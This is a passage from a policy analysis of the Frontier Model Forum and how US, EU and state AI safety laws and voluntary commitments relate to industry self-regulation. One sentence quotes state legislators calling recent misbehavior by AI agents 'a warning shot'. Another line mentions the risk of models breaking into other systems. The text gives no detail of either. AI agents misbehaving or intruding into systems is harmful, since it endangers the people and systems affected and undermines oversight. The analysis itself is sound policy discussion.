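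A company can still change its framework. It has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but neither law requires a regulator to approve the change. The laws would allow a rewrite like Anthropic's in February 2026, which withdrew an unconditional promise to stop, if the company explained it. Companies also have an incentive to keep their frameworks vague, because a firm promise exposes them to penalties that a vague one mostly avoids. OpenAI's separate document for legal purposes is some evidence against this worry, since it contains a plain promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

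The EU arrangement gives the regulator more information and enforcement power. Companies that sign the Code give the AI Office their full frameworks, though they may publish only a summary. The AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Five of the Forum's members signed the Code in 2025, and Meta refused.

### A route into compliance for the Forum's documents

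The first subject on California's list is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework, and New York's list starts the same way. Neither law defines industry consensus, but the Forum's documents are an obvious candidate because the Forum describes its first brief as a preliminary consensus among its members.

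Suppose a developer cites the Forum's report on capability assessments in its framework and commits to running one of the tests described there before every release. If it then releases a model without running the test, it has broken its own framework, and the Attorney General can sue. The Forum's advice would then be enforceable against that company, even though the Forum has no enforcement power.

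This depends on the company choosing to make the commitment. The law requires the company to describe its approach to best practices, and the company could explain that it prefers other methods. California also doesn't treat following industry practice as proof of compliance. INCITS 594 might eventually carry more weight, because it would have a good claim to be a "national standard".

### Influence or resemblance?

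Neither SB 53 nor New York's list of required subjects names the Forum. Both legislatures credited the major developers with having already made voluntary frameworks "an industry best practice". But they also found that not all developers reported enough, and gave this as their reason for making disclosure mandatory.

The history of SB 53 also points to influences other than the Forum. A July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), describes the bill as an attempt to carry out the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom had convened. The committee used the same group's report to justify adding capability thresholds. It also proposed yearly outside audits from 2030, which the final law does not require. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action.

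Two later changes fit the Forum's work better. The July version of the bill required a "safety and security protocol" and did not mention industry best practices in the list of what it should contain. By September, the bill required a "frontier AI framework", the term in the title of the Forum's June report, and included the clause on industry consensus. Someone may have taken the language from the Forum or one of its members, but the Forum lists no submission on SB 53, and the wording alone cannot show where it came from.

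New York's legislators mostly copied California. The Forum's 2024 brief is an unlikely origin for the EU Code's safety and security framework. Independent experts published the Code's first draft on 14 November 2024, only six days after the brief, and that draft already called for such a framework. The Forum could have influenced later drafts, but it lists no submission on the Code either. All these governments could draw on the Seoul Commitments and the companies' own frameworks, as the Forum had done.

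### The White House commitments

The US federal government chose voluntary promises instead. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement with President Trump. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball calls this four-point plan the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

The companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give the responsible staff enough power to stop models from breaking into other systems. They also accepted outside assessments and a board-level committee to review progress. Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

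Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse, so Duball calls the agreement a stopgap. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

Only four of the six signatories belong to the Forum, and two of its members, Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign. The promise of outside auditors goes further than the Forum's report on third-party assessments, which left companies to decide when an outside check was appropriate. A bill in Congress would go further still, requiring the largest developers to hire government-licensed verifiers and setting penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), published in July.

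## Did the Forum help the industry pre-empt regulation?

On the day the Forum launched, critics accused its founders of trying to pre-empt regulation by offering voluntary rules that would prevent, delay or shape the law. (This is different from the US legal doctrine of preemption, by which federal law overrides state law.) The accusation contains three claims: that voluntary rules delayed or replaced law, that the industry wrote what the law later required, and that shared standards burden smaller companies and those that let anyone download their models. Some of the Forum's members have fought regulation, but there is little evidence that they used the Forum to do it.

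### What the critics said

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told the Financial Times on the day the Forum launched that the companies' reassurances were "an attempt to avoid regulation; to assert the ability to self-regulate". She was very skeptical that they could regulate themselves. In the same story, reposted as Creative Collaboration's *Major AI companies form group to research, keep control of AI* (2023), she called for government to impose rules. She also thought that fears of machines taking over distracted people from data theft, surveillance and insecure work. She seems to have been criticizing the companies' promises in general, including the White House commitments.

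In Marketplace's *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators?* (2023), Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the non-profit Humane Intelligence, was asked about the Forum and compared relying on developers to understand AI's harms to "asking oil and gas companies to solve climate change". She wanted governments and civil society inside any such body. She admired Meta's Oversight Board because a trust pays its members and its decisions are enforceable. "We have enough advice," she said. She still thought any attempt at collaboration was a step in the right direction and hoped the Forum would quickly open up to outsiders, but more than three years later its members are still all AI companies.

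Futurism instead called the Forum "mostly symbolic" because no government could enforce its rules. A symbolic body might still help companies look responsible, but it could hardly hold back their rivals, so this criticism is hard to reconcile with the claim about smaller competitors.

Other critics addressed self-regulation in general. Zakrzewski and Tiku's launch-day Washington Post story, *AI companies form new safety body, while Congress plays catch up*, reported that consumer advocates see self-regulatory bodies as a diversion that derails legislation. Bender and Hanna's podcast episode *The White House And Big Tech Dance The Self-Regulation Tango* (2023) criticized the White House commitments.

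*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic critique. Regulatory capture means that an industry gains influence over the authorities supposed to oversee it. The researchers listed 27 ways this can happen and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. They did not try to measure how far capture has gone, so their count shows which methods appear in news coverage but not how well they work.

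### Did voluntary rules delay or replace law?

To prove that the Forum helped the industry pre-empt regulation, critics would need evidence that legislators dropped or weakened a bill because voluntary rules seemed to make it unnecessary, or company documents describing a plan to bring this about. No such evidence about the Forum seems to be public.

Some circumstantial evidence suggests that the Forum helped the industry pre-empt regulation. A CNN story at the launch, carried in KTVZ's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announce industry group*, noted that developers were coalescing around voluntary guardrails just before an expected push for binding law in the US and the EU. The EU still adopted its AI Act the next year. Congress has passed nothing comparable, but it had also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, so its inaction on AI can be explained without the Forum.

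At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, repeated her government's view that it was too early to legislate on AI safety, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. The voluntary commitments probably made waiting easier to defend, but they were not the original reason for it, because the government already held that view.

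The positions that members took under their own names are better evidence:

| Measure | Members in favor | Members against, or with another proposal |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | Google, Meta and OpenAI |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic | OpenAI asked the state to accept other commitments instead |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed | Meta refused to sign |
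| Draft White House order on a standards body (2026) | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reportedly sought a federal role | Meta's chief executive reportedly opposed it |

SB 1047 is the clearest case of delay. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety protocols and hire outside auditors. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Many start-ups and several Democratic members of Congress opposed the bill too. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their cost and size rather than the risks of their use.

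The three members' opposition probably helped delay a California law by a year. But the Forum published its first brief on frameworks almost six weeks after the veto, too late for anyone to cite it against the bill.

In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI came closer to asking for a substitute for state law. It proposed that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following month, and Newsom signed it without a general exemption of that kind.

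Some people at these companies have also put money into politics. Birhane and colleagues point to a political fund that has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies", and whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In November 2025, the fund chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target.

Many supporters of voluntary commitments wanted them to lead to law. The Center for AI Safety expressed that hope in 2023 in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul Commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", Tech Monitor reported.

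Legislators in California and New York made an existing voluntary practice compulsory. By September 2026, sponsors of three state laws had issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), in which they called recent misbehavior by AI agents "a warning shot to us all".

The claim is more plausible at the federal level, where the White House commitments of 2026 take the place of a law. But those commitments were between the president and individual companies, not the Forum.

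Some people would also welcome voluntary rules in place of law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) called the White House commitments in many ways a positive step and a path toward a self-regulation standard, though he thought they left questions unanswered. Someone who prefers self-regulation on principle would consider voluntary rules a success if they prevented a bad law. Bender's disagreement with that position is mostly about whether government should write the rules, so better evidence about the Forum's motives wouldn't settle it.

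### Did the industry write the content of the law?

The best proof would be a passage in a bill that came from a Forum document, with drafts or correspondence showing who put it there. The closest examples are SB 53's late adoption of the term "frontier AI framework" and its clause on industry consensus, but nobody has shown where those came from.

The claim is true in a looser sense. Companies published the first frameworks, legislators described them as best practice, and the state laws still let each company set its own thresholds. But this reflects the influence of individual companies and of METR, which is not part of the industry. Much the same would probably have happened without the Forum.

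Birhane and colleagues write that the EU Code was weakened at each stage of drafting, with industry taking part, until human rights protections became optional. This may well show industry influence. On severe risks, however, the final Code requires more than the Forum does, including outside evaluators in most cases.

Defenders reply that governments cannot write sensible rules without the companies' technical knowledge. Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Confino in 2023 that outsiders would always know less about a system than the people who built it. "Regulators will always be behind," he said. He expected lawmakers to be cautious about the Forum but use it, and he thought lawmakers, not the companies, were responsible for preventing undue influence. Shared practice can also make a law more workable, because companies and regulators already know which tests are possible.

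This argument is good for some parts of a framework and weak for others. Developers probably know best how to draw out a model's full abilities in a test. But they have no special knowledge of how much risk the public should accept, and the Forum has said that others should take part in that discussion. Yet California and New York left that decision, among others, to the companies.

### Do shared standards burden smaller and open-weight rivals?

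An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its developer cannot monitor every user or withdraw the model later, so the developer has more difficulty meeting a standard that relies on those safeguards. Tests and audits also cost small companies proportionally more. To show actual harm, critics would need evidence that a shared standard had caused a company to delay a model, lose customers or leave the market, or that Forum members had lobbied for rules designed to restrict their rivals.

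There is little sign so far that the Forum has disadvantaged smaller companies or developers of open-weight models. Its guidance is not binding, and SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with large revenues. Meta, then the best-known open-weight developer among the large US companies, joined ten months after the launch. The Forum's reports also allow for Meta's approach of judging a model by the risk it adds.

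Members' early statements about open models differed. In June 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company was "not advocating to go regulate open source models" or to stop small companies, as Zakrzewski and Tiku reported. Anthropic's Dario Amodei did not object to Meta's model at the time, Llama 2, but was "very concerned about where it's going" and thought that advanced open models could pose catastrophic dangers. This safety concern could be sincere and still be convenient for a company that sells closed models.

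*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay published by the teaching and research group fast.ai, argues for regulating the use of AI models instead of their development. It proposes making those who apply a model directly liable, supports disclosure rules, and warns against a cure "worse than the disease". Under that approach, a small developer would not need a frontier safety framework just to publish a model.

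The complaint became sharper in September 2026, when three Forum members were discussing a new standards body. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant US developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he accepted the need for guardrails but disputed "who writes them" and who gets to participate. Gomez competes with these companies and was objecting to a body that did not yet exist, so his complaint is mainly a warning. It would become much more serious if customers or governments required that body's approval.

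### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The idea for the new body came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In July 2026, he proposed that the US create an organization, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms. Later that month, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the Trump administration could soon agree on such a body.

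FINRA is a private organization, but federal law generally requires firms that sell securities to the American public to belong to it. It can fine or expel its members. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it and approves most of its rules.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea. Most other details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Its article *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that the talks began before Amodei publicly called on companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 24 September, its *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight.

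Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly wanted a federal role first. According to Stan's summary of the report, this effort stopped because too few Trump administration officials backed a draft executive order. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a fuller summary in Chinese, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the government's involvement. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before it went any further. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) also reported that Zuckerberg had advised Trump against a standards body.

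If this account is right, three of the Forum's founders turned to self-regulation after failing to get government oversight, which is nearly the opposite of what Bender described. Another Forum member helped block that oversight. The account also makes the three companies look good, and some of the unnamed sources may work for them.

The planned body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would reportedly:

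- support outside tests of models before release
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specify how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- set qualifications for outside auditors

The organizers had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. The government's CAISI already does some of this work, but some of those involved thought it lacked the resources to do enough. The organizers were considering people for the top posts, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump White House, and Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, as scientific adviser. They had not yet approached everyone on the list.

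The authority's work would overlap with the Forum's, and it is unclear how the two would divide it. The Forum has no power to carry out several of the planned tasks. For example, it can describe what makes a good outside assessor, but it does not certify any, and it can recommend that companies keep their promises, but it does not check whether they do. The three companies could have tried to give the Forum these powers, but they reportedly chose to create a new body instead. This suggests that a body built on consensus among six companies was too slow or too divided for the purpose, especially with Meta opposed, though none of the three has publicly given that reason.

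A new organization would not by itself remove the Forum's main weakness. FINRA can discipline brokerages because they need its membership to do business, but an AI developer could refuse to join the authority or leave after an unwelcome finding. Meta and many developers of open-weight models are reportedly not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though the authority could add them later if their models became capable enough. Companies that paid for the authority and chose its leaders would also have some influence over its standards. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) describes this as the question of who chooses the watchdogs.

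An unnamed person who had worked with the Forum was skeptical for another reason. According to 李, this person thought that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new institutions to answer public worries without necessarily solving the underlying problem.

The companies reportedly hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or in early 2027. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that it had started work, and no published rules on who would have to join or what would happen to a developer that failed a test.
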